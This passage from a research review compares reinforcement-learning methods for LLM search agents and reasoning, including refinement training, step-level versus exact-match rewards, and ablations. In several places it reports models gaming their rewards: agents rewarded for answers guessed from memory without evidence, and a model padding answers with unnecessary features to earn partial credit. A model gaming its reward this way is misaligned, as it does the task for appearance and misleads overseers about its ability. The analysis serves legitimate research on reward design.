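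Han and colleagues trained on about 40,000 general instructions and tested on ten other datasets. The average score rose from 60.9% to 69.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 55.9% to 61.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Two datasets account for about four fifths of Qwen2.5-7B's gain. Its score rose from 46.0% to 75.0% on MMLU, a knowledge test, and from 31.6% to 49.9% on XSum, a summarisation task. Its average on the other eight rose by 1.4 points, although one score fell considerably, from 64.7% to 57.0% on Winogrande, a test of common sense. Han and colleagues point out that revision cannot supply knowledge the model lacks, so the 29-point gain on MMLU probably has other causes as well.

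Asking Qwen2.5-7B to revise as it wrote, with no training, lowered its average to 40.2%, so the extra step alone does not explain the gains. In an ablation that rewarded every revision, useful or not, the average was 56.2%, barely above the untrained model. No run keeps the accuracy reward and removes revision, so the experiments do not establish the claimed out-of-domain benefit of refinement. The accuracy reward is also not an exact match, and there is no model trained with an exact-match reward for comparison.

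In *Learning to Refine*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a model write four complete solutions and then a fifth after reading them. They trained the model, GSR-7B, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, with no reinforcement learning. Half of the 368,000 training examples were ordinary solutions. Each of the others contained a problem, four attempts at it, and a stronger model's improved solution to imitate. They deliberately included many examples in which all four attempts were wrong.

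The natural baseline for this method is majority voting, which takes the most common of the four answers. Voting fails if all four are wrong, but GSR-7B reached the right answer in 5.9% of such cases on AIME 2024. When exactly one attempt was right, GSR-7B succeeded 60.2% of the time, against 18.8% for voting. Some of these successes could come from solving the problem afresh rather than from using the earlier attempts. On the whole test, refining scored 66.0%, against 60.7% for voting over five answers, which allows for the extra attempt.

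Wang and colleagues tested out-of-domain performance on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. With GSR-7B, refining scored 7.2% higher than majority voting, but with the original model it scored 7.6% lower. These differences are relative, so if voting scored 40%, a 7.2% improvement would be 2.9 points. The original model solved 12.9% of the puzzles in a single attempt, so its loss is probably about one point.

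This is modest evidence that skill at refining can carry over from mathematics to logic. That skill is hard to separate from the model's general improvement, because GSR-7B also solved 37.3% of the puzzles in a single attempt, so the attempts it read were much better than the original model's. Wang and colleagues ran a suitable ablation, training separate models on ordinary solutions only, refinement examples only and an equal mixture, with 20,000 examples each. After refining, the three models scored 44.3%, 45.0% and 51.5% on AIME 2024. This comparison covered only competition mathematics, so it does not show what refinement training adds out of domain. No version of GSR-7B was trained on a reward, so its results are not direct evidence of how to repair a model that an exact-match reward has made too narrow.

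In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model revises its answers only during training and answers directly at test time, so any gain can't come from extra work at test time. During training, the model makes an attempt, sees the result, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. It then learns to produce its successful second attempts without the reflection. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B earned an average reward of 0.56, compared with 0.45 after ordinary RLVR with a similar amount of sampling. It earned 0.48 when trained with a second attempt but no written reflection, so most of the gain came from the reflection. Olmo-3-7B, the other model tested, gained much less, from 0.47 to 0.50. Both models were tested only on the task they were trained on, so the results don't show whether the gains transfer to other tasks.

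### Search agents that correct their course

*ReSeek* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trains a search agent to judge whether each set of results is useful. If the agent judges a set useless, it must search again, and it ignores those results when choosing what to do next. A separate reranker model scores how closely the retrieved text relates to the reference answer. The agent receives a reward if its judgment agrees with that score and a penalty if it does not.

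This reward could lead the reranker to mark some useful results as useless. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the agent has to find the birth date of the creator of the cartoon *Saddle Rash*. The first search reveals only the creator's name, Loren Bouchard. The agent needs this name for its next search, but the retrieved text may bear little relation to the reference answer, which is a date.

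Li and colleagues trained their agent, ReSeek, on the same two datasets as *Search-R1*. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 4.8 points higher than *Search-R1* in-domain and 3.3 points higher on the usual five out-of-domain datasets. The 3-billion-parameter version led by 3.9 points in-domain and 1.7 points out-of-domain. If self-correction mainly improved transfer, the out-of-domain lead should have been larger. ReSeek was also trained with GRPO, while the *Search-R1* scores come from agents trained with PPO, so the judging step may not explain the whole lead.

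Li and colleagues also built FictionalHot, a test on which memorised facts are useless. They sampled questions from the seven usual datasets and had GPT-5 replace real people and things with invented ones. Taylor Swift, for instance, became "Lila Starling". GPT-5 also wrote encyclopedia articles about the invented subjects, with new facts to serve as answers, and the researchers added these articles to the copy of Wikipedia that the agents search.

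| Method | 7B on FictionalHot (%) | 3B on FictionalHot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One search, then an answer | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| *Search-R1* | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| ReSeek | 6.1 | 5.9 |

*Search-R1*'s score of about 3% may partly reflect a reliance on memory for ordinary questions, but memory can't explain the whole drop. On Natural Questions, one search lifts the untrained 7-billion-parameter model more than 20 points above its score from memory. On FictionalHot, the same method scores only 1.2%, although the answers are in the collection. Something about the test must make the articles hard to find or the answers hard to match. None of the methods receives the right article directly, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty lies in the search. *Search-R1* still did better than both untrained methods in the table, so its low score doesn't mean that training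 degraded the model. ReSeek scored higher still, but it got about 94% of the questions wrong.

Li and colleagues ran no ablation that removes only the judging step. They did remove the reranker's reward while keeping the step, and the 3-billion-parameter agent's score on FictionalHot fell to 2.5%. Its average over all eight datasets was 25.9%, below the 28.8% of *Search-R1*, which does no judging. So judging without a reward for good judgments seems to have been worse than not judging. ReSeek's advantage may come mostly from the extra reward, and it remains unproven that self-correction helps transfer.

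*WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent submit more than one answer during training. The agent first learns by supervised fine-tuning from long searches that include mistakes and corrections. In reinforcement learning, it receives the token F1 score of each answer it submits, and can keep searching and try again if the score is low. Each attempt multiplies the final reward by a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, a perfect answer would earn 0.9 on the first attempt and 0.81 on the second. In testing, the agent gets only one attempt.

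WebSeer's largest leads over *Search-R1* come from an unequal comparison. All three agents in this table have 14 billion parameters, and a language model graded their answers.

| Agent | Source it searched | FanOutQA (%) | FRAMES (%) | SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Search-R1* | Local copy of Wikipedia | 12.6 | 29.5 | 36.4 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-14B | Live web | 45.5 | 52.7 | 85.7 |
| WebSeer | Live web | 55.4 | 56.1 | 90.0 |

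WebSeer leads *Search-R1* by an average of 41 points, but the untrained model already leads *Search-R1* by 35, so training accounts for at most 6 points. The live web may not be the only other advantage, because the untrained model also scored 65.4% on SimpleQA in what appears to be a local-search run (its HotpotQA score in the same comparison matches its local result). WebSeer's tools include one that reads a whole page and answers a question about it, which could explain part of the lead that live web access doesn't.

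He and colleagues also ran the agents on the same local copy of Wikipedia, which is a much fairer comparison. WebSeer averaged 59.1% on three out-of-domain datasets, against 52.7% for *Search-R1* and 49.3% for the untrained model. On MuSiQue, *Search-R1* was slightly ahead, with 36.9% against 35.0%. WebSeer led *Search-R1* by 6.4 points out of domain and by 9.8 points on the four datasets that He and colleagues count as in-domain, so its advantage, like ReSeek's, was not larger on unfamiliar datasets.

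Their ablation comes closer than most to isolating the effect of revision on out-of-domain performance. They limit the agent to one answer per question during reinforcement learning and report results on HotpotQA, which was in-domain, and SimpleQA, which was not among the in-domain datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA (%) | SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 65.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.8 | 76.2 |
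| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with one answer | 67.3 | 76.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with several answers | 70.9 | 78.9 |

Allowing several answers added 3.6 points on HotpotQA (in-domain) and 2.9 on SimpleQA (out of domain), or about 19 and 15 questions out of 512. Reinforcement learning with one answer did not improve on supervised fine-tuning, so the gain from the later stage seems to have come from the chance to try again. Both versions had already learned from examples containing corrections, so the ablation measures the value of repeated submissions, not of revision as a whole. Most of WebSeer's improvement on SimpleQA came from the supervised stage, but He and colleagues do not report a version trained on similar searches without the corrections.

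## Rewards for intermediate steps

Many researchers suspect that outcome rewards train search agents to guess from memory instead of finding evidence, and they propose rewarding good searches directly. Several systems trained this way do well on unseen datasets. But in the best-controlled comparison of search agents, a plain exact-match reward did about as well as more elaborate methods.

### Right answers without the evidence

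Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, measured how often agents earn rewards without the evidence. They took 9,000 training questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, and looked for each question's listed supporting documents in the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that most of these agents search. The evidence was missing for 3,321 questions. An agent training with an exact-match reward still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once in eight attempts, and 831 correctly every time.

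One success in eight attempts proves little, because a guess that is right 10% of the time will succeed at least once in 57% of groups of eight. Eight successes are much less likely to be luck, since guessing between two options would produce them on only one question in 256. The model probably remembered most of the answers it got right all eight times, or found them on pages that the datasets do not list.

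The 831 questions that the agent always answered correctly gave GRPO no training signal. The other 866 questions, about a tenth of the training set, changed the model, but much of that change may have come from rewarding answers the agent reached by memory or luck.

Zhao and colleagues measured the damage by adding the missing documents to the collection and training the agent again. The table compares the two exact-match agents, both built on Qwen3-8B and tested with the complete collection.

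| Test dataset | Trained with documents missing (%) | Trained with all documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA (in-domain) | 60.8 | 70.6 |
| HotpotQA (in-domain) | 51.1 | 57.9 |
| MuSiQue (in-domain) | 20.1 | 27.0 |
| Bamboogle (out-of-domain) | 45.2 | 47.0 |
| PopQA (out-of-domain) | 42.6 | 42.8 |

Without the documents, the agent scored 7 to 10 points lower on the datasets it trained on, but less than 2 points lower on the others. If rewarding guesses mainly harmed transfer, the larger drops should have been out of domain.

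Some of the in-domain loss is unrelated to guessing, because an agent with the complete collection can learn to search from 3,321 more questions. When Zhao and colleagues left those questions out of training, the average score was about 46% with either collection. When they included them, it was 43.7% without the evidence and 49.5% with it. Training on questions with missing evidence therefore seems to have lowered the score by about 2 points, and losing them as useful practice by about 3.5. The split is rough, because changing the batch size moved the same agent's score by about 2 points.

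### Labelling steps with a stronger model

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, built RAG-Gym, a framework in which a stronger model judges an agent's individual steps. They produced the labels as follows:

1. An untrained agent attempts 1,000 questions from HotpotQA or from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The researchers keep only the attempts that end in the right answer.
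2. At each point in those attempts, the agent proposes several next steps. A step is either a search query or a final answer.
3. GPT-4o ranks the proposals. Its instructions are to assume that the agent knows nothing about the subject, so that answering ranks highly only when the retrieved text already supports an answer. Precise queries should rank above vague ones, and new queries above repeated ones.
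4. The ranking gives pairs of a better and a worse step from the same point.

Xiong and colleagues used these pairs to train the agent with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better step more likely relative to the worse one. They also used the pairs to train a critic, a separate model that scores proposed steps. At test time, the agent proposes ten candidate steps and takes the one the critic scores highest.

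Their full system, Re²Search++, also chooses its searches differently from most agents. Before each search, it drafts an answer, finds the first claim that its sources do not support, and searches for that. When asked for the father of the last surviving Canadian "father of Confederation", other agents searched for lists of such fathers. Re²Search drafted an answer that named William Lyon Mackenzie King, found that its sources did not support this, and tried to identify the right person first.

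Re²Search++, trained on HotpotQA, scored higher on Bamboogle than two agents trained with outcome rewards, one by Jin and colleagues and the other by Song and colleagues. None of the three was trained on Bamboogle. Re²Search++ also retrieved more of the supporting documents on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA.

These results fit the case for step rewards, but they don't isolate the effect of the labels, because Re²Search++ also drafts answers before searching, chooses among ten proposals at each step, and learned from a much stronger model's judgments. A fair test would change only the reward.

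Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, came closer to such a test. In their method, ReasonRAG, GPT-4o works through the training questions, exploring several possible next steps at each point. To score a partial attempt, it finishes the attempt $k$ times, and a program calculates

$$Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\alpha^{n_i}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the token F1 score of the $i$-th final answer, $n_i$ is the number of steps in that attempt, and $\alpha$ is a number up to 1 that penalises long attempts. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.9 and GPT-4o finishes an attempt twice, once correctly in three steps and once with a wrong answer. The score is then $0.9^3/2$, or about 0.36. Zhang and colleagues collected 13,289 pairs of steps with different scores, from 4,603 questions, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO.

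For comparison, they trained the same model with the outcome reward from *Search-R1*, once on the same questions and once on about twice as many. The table shows exact-match scores.

| Dataset | Before training (%) | Outcome reward, 5,000 questions (%) | Outcome reward, 10,000 questions (%) | Step labels, 5,000 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (in-domain) | 35.6 | 23.0 | 39.5 | 41.5 |
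| HotpotQA (in-domain) | 23.7 | 28.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (in-domain) | 15.2 | 32.0 | 40.5 | 43.6 |
| Bamboogle (out-of-domain) | 28.0 | 17.5 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| MuSiQue (out-of-domain) | 7.7 | 5.9 | 12.6 | 12.8 |

After training on 5,000 questions with the exact-match outcome reward, the model scored below its starting point on both unseen datasets. However, its largest drop was on PopQA, which was in the training data, and with 10,000 questions it finished above its starting score on every dataset. Too little training or an unstable run explains the drops better than overfitting to the training datasets.

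With step labels, ReasonRAG beat the larger outcome-reward run by 1.7 to 3.1 points in domain, but out of domain by only 0.2 points on MuSiQue and about seven questions on Bamboogle. The more convincing benefit is that ReasonRAG needed half as many training questions. However, the runs differed in more than the reward, because ReasonRAG also learned from GPT-4o's attempts and used a different training algorithm. Copying GPT-4o was not enough on its own. Supervised fine-tuning on only the better step from each pair gave 17.6% on Bamboogle, so the model seems to have needed the worse steps as well.

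### Training search before answering

In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang and colleagues rewarded searches without help from a stronger model. They first looked for faults in agents trained with exact-match rewards. In 23.4% of its attempts, the 3-billion-parameter agent did not search, repeated a query or issued an invalid one. Its searches found the reference answer in 43.2% of these attempts, compared with 64.5% of the others. The faults may not have caused all of this difference, because a hard question can lead both to repeated queries and to failure.

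Wang and colleagues' method, DeSA, has two stages. The first rewards the agent only for retrieving the reference answer, and the second uses the exact-match reward. They trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested on the usual seven datasets.

For the 3-billion-parameter model, DeSA raised the out-of-domain average from 32.4% with exact match alone to 36.3%, while the in-domain average stayed at about 36%. This is what one would expect if rewarding searches improved transfer. More than half of the gain came from Bamboogle, where the score rose from 23.2% to 34.7%, or by about 14 questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, DeSA's gain was larger in-domain (3.9 points) than out of domain (1.6 points), and its Bamboogle score was slightly lower than with exact match alone (39.5% versus 40.0%).

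Faulty attempts fell to 14.6% after the search stage and then to 7.0% after the exact-match stage, even though that stage rewarded only final answers. An exact-match reward can evidently improve searching in an agent that already searches fairly well. Using it from the start causes trouble, perhaps because a small model then has to learn to search and to answer at the same time.

With a reward for retrieval alone, answer accuracy dropped abruptly about 50 updates into the first stage, even though the agent kept finding more of the reference answers. When Wang and colleagues started the second stage after this drop, the agent took much longer to recover and training was less stable.

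### Four methods under the same conditions

Zhao and colleagues compared an exact-match reward with three methods that give separate credit to each step. All four were built on GRPO and used the same code, the same 9,000 questions and the corrected collection of documents.

- Exact match gives every token in a response the same advantage.
- GiGPO compares the steps that different attempts took from similar situations. A step's value is the final reward, reduced for each further step before the end.
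- Tree-GRPO starts several attempts from a shared beginning, so that a difference in their results must come from what happened after they split.
- IGPO rewards a search for making the reference answer more probable. If the model gives that answer a probability of 10% before a search and 40% after it, the reward is $\ln 0.4 - \ln 0.1 \approx 1.39$. IGPO also rewards the final answer, using token F1 instead of exact match.

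Of the three step-based methods, only IGPO has a source of reward other than the final answer. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO divide the credit for that answer more finely. Zhao and colleagues left out methods that need a stronger model, so their results do not apply directly to labels like those in RAG-Gym.

They tested five combinations of model and search format. In the JSON format, the agent writes each search as structured data. In the tag format, it puts the query between two markers, as in *Search-R1*. Each cell below gives the exact-match score on Bamboogle, then on PopQA, the two datasets not used in training.

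| Model and search format | Exact match (%) | GiGPO (%) | IGPO (%) | Tree-GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, JSON | 47.0 / 42.8 | 52.0 / 42.7 | 47.4 / 44.6 | 43.8 / 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, JSON | 45.8 / 40.4 | 41.6 / 40.8 | 33.8 / 36.1 | 38.6 / 41.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 49.4 / 37.5 | 52.5 / 45.6 | 48.4 / 40.1 | 47.8 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 40.8 / 35.0 | 38.8 / 42.3 | 39.6 / 38.5 | 39.0 / 39.3 |
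| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, tags | 42.6 / 41.3 | 44.0 / 43.1 | 23.2 / 43.3 | 40.4 / 40.7 |

Exact match had the highest average score across the five test datasets in three of the five settings, by margins of 0.4 to 2.0 points. In the other two, it scored 3.0 points below GiGPO and 1.7 points below Tree-GRPO, the best methods in those settings. These averages mostly reflect in-domain performance, because three of the four large test sets were in-domain and Bamboogle supplied only 125 of the 4,125 questions.

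Exact match looks weaker out of domain, where it scored best in two of the five settings on Bamboogle and in none on PopQA. Picking the best of three rivals after seeing the results favors the rivals, so GiGPO alone is a fairer comparison. Averaged over the five settings, GiGPO scored 3.5 points higher than exact match on PopQA and 0.7 points higher on Bamboogle, but 1.3 points lower on the three in-domain datasets. These results modestly support the idea that crediting individual steps helps transfer.

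However, the PopQA result may come from agents searching less. PopQA questions usually need one search, while all the training questions needed several. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the IGPO agent learned to search exactly once and had the best PopQA score in that setting, despite an average score of only 29.7%. GiGPO agents also searched less than exact-match agents in all five settings, which would help on PopQA whether or not they had learned anything more general.

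Chance and technical settings also have large effects on scores. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tags, the exact-match agent trailed GiGPO by 7.3 points on PopQA. When Zhao and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 questions to 64, the agent scored 42.2% and led GiGPO by one point. The search format had an equally large effect. With an exact-match reward, Qwen3-8B averaged 49.5% with JSON and 42.4% with tags.

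The comparison shows that rewarding individual steps does not guarantee a better agent. It also did not protect agents from missing evidence, since training with the incomplete collection lowered the average scores of the three step-based methods by 2 to 5 points. Because the comparison is between trained agents, it does not show whether any of the four rewards made a model worse than it was before training.

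### How step rewards changed the searching

Zhao and colleagues ran the Qwen3-8B agents on 2,000 unused questions to see what the agents had learned about searching. Before each search, they asked the untrained model to write the next query from the same history. They compared the two sets of results by the share of supporting documents found and the share of documents that repeated earlier results.

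| Method | Searches per question | Supporting documents found, untrained → trained (%) | Repeated documents, untrained → trained (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2.00 | 41.7 → 37.2 | 7.9 → 4.2 | 64.0 |
| GiGPO | 1.67 | 40.0 → 49.6 | 7.6 → 10.5 | 63.5 |
| IGPO | 3.00 | 43.6 → 43.1 | 36.0 → 40.2 | 66.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.05 | 42.6 → 39.8 | 8.7 → 26.5 | 59.5 |

Training with exact match made individual queries less effective, which supports the complaint that rewarding answers does not teach good searching. But the agent also repeated itself less, and its final accuracy was slightly higher than GiGPO's.

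GiGPO improved the queries most and made the agent stop sooner. Zhao and colleagues attribute both changes to the way it discounts rewards. If credit falls by 10% with each step back from the end, the last step of a correct attempt gets 1, the step before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. Actions that finish the task quickly therefore get the most credit, even when another search would have been worthwhile.

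IGPO had the opposite effect. When an answer is wrong, its final reward is close to zero and the rewards for searches determine most of the update, so the agent learns to keep searching. It made three searches per question, and 40% of the documents it retrieved were repeats. Zhao and colleagues describe these effects as over-correction, because each method improved one part of searching but made another worse. IGPO still scored highest on these questions, so its extra searches wasted time more than they reduced accuracy.

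An agent's search habits matter when the search limit changes. An exact-match agent trained with up to eight searches scored 44.3% when allowed eight and 21.0% when allowed only four. The corresponding GiGPO agent scored 43.4% either way because it averaged fewer than two searches. Stopping early made it more robust to the lower limit, though not more accurate than the exact-match agent with the eight searches allowed in training.

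Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for longer with each method. In most runs, the score peaked in the first half of training and then declined. When the training set had only 9,000 or 15,000 different questions, at least one method collapsed. Training for too long could therefore still lower the score, even with step-level credit.

### Denser rewards on other tasks

Process rewards are easier to define in school mathematics, where a worked solution supplies the intermediate results. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 if the final number was right.

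The model trained with the process reward scored 63.7% on the GSM8K test set, and the one trained with the outcome reward scored 53.8%. The 9.9-point gap on 1,319 questions is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but each figure comes from a single training run. The test was also in-domain, so it shows that a very small model learned more from the denser reward, but it doesn't show that the model generalised better to other tasks.

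The paper's results contradict its abstract, which also credits the process reward with better reasoning. On 45 questions, 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% for the untrained one. The process-trained model's solutions were also the furthest from the reference length. It had learned to write many correct calculations without combining them into a sound argument.

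Partial credit did not help a model assign hospital billing codes. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to read a summary of a hospital stay and assign one of more than 700 codes. A code depends on the main diagnosis or procedure and on how serious any complications were. The table shows the three rewards and each resulting model's accuracy on 26,244 cases.

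| Reward | Whole code right | Only the main diagnosis right | Only the complications right | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40.1 |
| Dense | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 38.5 |
| Balanced | 2 | 1 | 1 | 38.1 |

The strict reward, the closest of the three to exact match, did best. The dense reward gave generous credit for the main diagnosis but did not improve accuracy on it, which was 52.5%, against 52.8% with the strict reward. The researchers suspect that partial credit lets a model settle for the easier part of the task. The differences between the rewards are small, and several changes to the algorithm moved the score by a similar amount. The rewards also applied to parts of the answer instead of steps towards it. "Out-of-distribution" in the title means that billing codes are rare in the text on which language models first train. But the test cases came from the same hospital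 dataset as the training cases, so they were in-domain for the reinforcement learning.

In *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) measured transfer to environments not used in training. They trained a model to advise a second model carrying out tasks in text-based environments with unstated rules, such as a ban on holding two objects at once. The simple reward was 1 if the second model's score rose after the advice and 0 if it did not. A finer reward also subtracted 0.05 for every step before the first rise. When both were trained on the same data for 400 updates, the finer reward helped more in the two training environments but had little effect in the three others, and Chen and colleagues kept the simple reward.

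Another of their experiments supports the argument that one reward is hard to divide among many decisions. When the adviser gave advice several times during a task and every piece received the same final reward, training became less stable. With more than six pieces, it collapsed within about 100 updates. Training worked best with one piece of advice per attempt. Breaking long tasks into shorter ones solved the problem of assigning credit without rewarding intermediate steps.

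### Label quality and the base model

Training a critic on bad step labels can work worse than using no step labels at all. Xiong and colleagues trained several critics, each on different labels, and used them to guide an agent on 2WikiMultihopQA, which was new to the critics. The agent's token F1 score was 57.9% with a critic trained on GPT-4o's step labels and 55.6% with one trained only on whether final answers were right. It fell to 49.6% with a critic trained on rollout labels, which rate a step by how often attempts that continue from it reach the right answer.

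Rollout labels have the same weakness as an outcome reward. If the model already remembers the answer, it answers correctly even after a useless search, and the search gets a good label. To prevent this, GPT-4o was instructed to ignore what the agent might already know. Its labels also agreed well with those of medically trained researchers (85.8% on MedQA). Still, training with these labels scored only 2.3 points higher than training without step labels.

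ReasonRAG also scores steps by how attempts end, yet it worked well. Its attempts came from GPT-4o instead of a small model, its formula penalised unnecessary steps, and its labels trained the agent itself instead of a critic. Any of these differences could explain the better result, but neither study tested them separately.

The number of labels matters too, at least in medicine. A critic trained on 250 MedQA examples made the agent perform worse than it did with no critic, while one trained on 1,000 made it perform better. On the general question sets, 250 examples were enough to help.

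In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, how well IGPO's step reward worked depended strongly on the base model. With the tag format, IGPO averaged 42.9% on Qwen3-8B, 38.1% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 29.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. The corresponding scores for exact match were 42.4%, 39.6% and 45.5%. IGPO measures progress by the model's own probabilities, and Zhao and colleagues argue that without instruction tuning these are too unreliable to show whether a search has helped. DeSA avoids this problem by checking the retrieved text for the reference answer, which may be why it helped even a 3-billion-parameter model.

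### Weights and padded answers

Rewarding both steps and answers requires choosing how much weight to give each. Palandye and colleagues tried three mixtures on GSM8K. Accuracy was 61.1% with 90% of the weight on steps, 57.4% with an equal split, and 49.3% with 10% on steps, which was lower than with the outcome reward alone. They suggest that the two signals conflicted, but they ran each mixture only once, so the drop could also be chance.

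The stated weights can be misleading under GRPO. When every answer in a group is wrong, a step reward with a weight of only 10% can determine the whole update, as AutoRefine's bonus for notes can. Wang and colleagues used the two rewards in turn instead of mixing them. Their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 36.3% over the seven datasets after training in two stages, 35.0% after training on an equal mixture, and 33.6% after training on exact match alone.

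Badly chosen reward weights can do harm even when the checker makes no mistakes. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) asked a 4-billion-parameter model why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the destination of the data. The model must name a set of features that guarantees the decision, but would no longer do so if any feature were removed. It has 30 turns to test altered requests or ask whether a set is sufficient. A program finds every correct answer by checking all possible requests.

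For a model that answers without being cut off, the first reward was

$$r = 0.15 + 0.25\,\text{recall} + 0.15\,\text{precision} + 0.25\,S + 0.20\,E - 0.01\,n.$$

$S$ is 1 if the named features are sufficient, $E$ is 1 if the answer is exactly right, and $n$ is the number of altered requests that the model tested. Only the last term concerns intermediate steps. Within 25 updates, the reward rose slightly, but the share of exactly right answers fell from 58% to 33% and the average number of unnecessary features rose from 0.5 to 2.0.

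Under these weights, a model that is unsure does better to name too many features than too few. Suppose the only correct answer has two features. Before the deduction for tests, naming exactly those two earns 1.0, adding an unnecessary third earns 0.75, and leaving out one of the two earns only about 0.43.

Arunkumar and colleagues then raised the weight on exact answers to 0.50 and subtracted 0.05 for each unnecessary feature. Accuracy on 64 held-out requests rose from 53% before training to 56% after it, a difference of two requests. The model had stopped testing altered requests and used all 30 turns to check whether sets were sufficient. In a second run from another copy of the starting model, accuracy fell to 6%. The new weights removed the incentive to add unnecessary features but did not make training reliable.

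These reinforcement-learning results are in-domain, but the same researchers also tested how well a procedure learned by imitation transfers. They used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on 2,000 examples of a simple algorithm that removes one feature at a time and checks whether the rest are sufficient. The model was exactly right on 92% of requests under the original policy and 48% under three unfamiliar ones. It had learned to make ten checks, one for each feature of the original policy, and made about ten even when a new policy had only three features.
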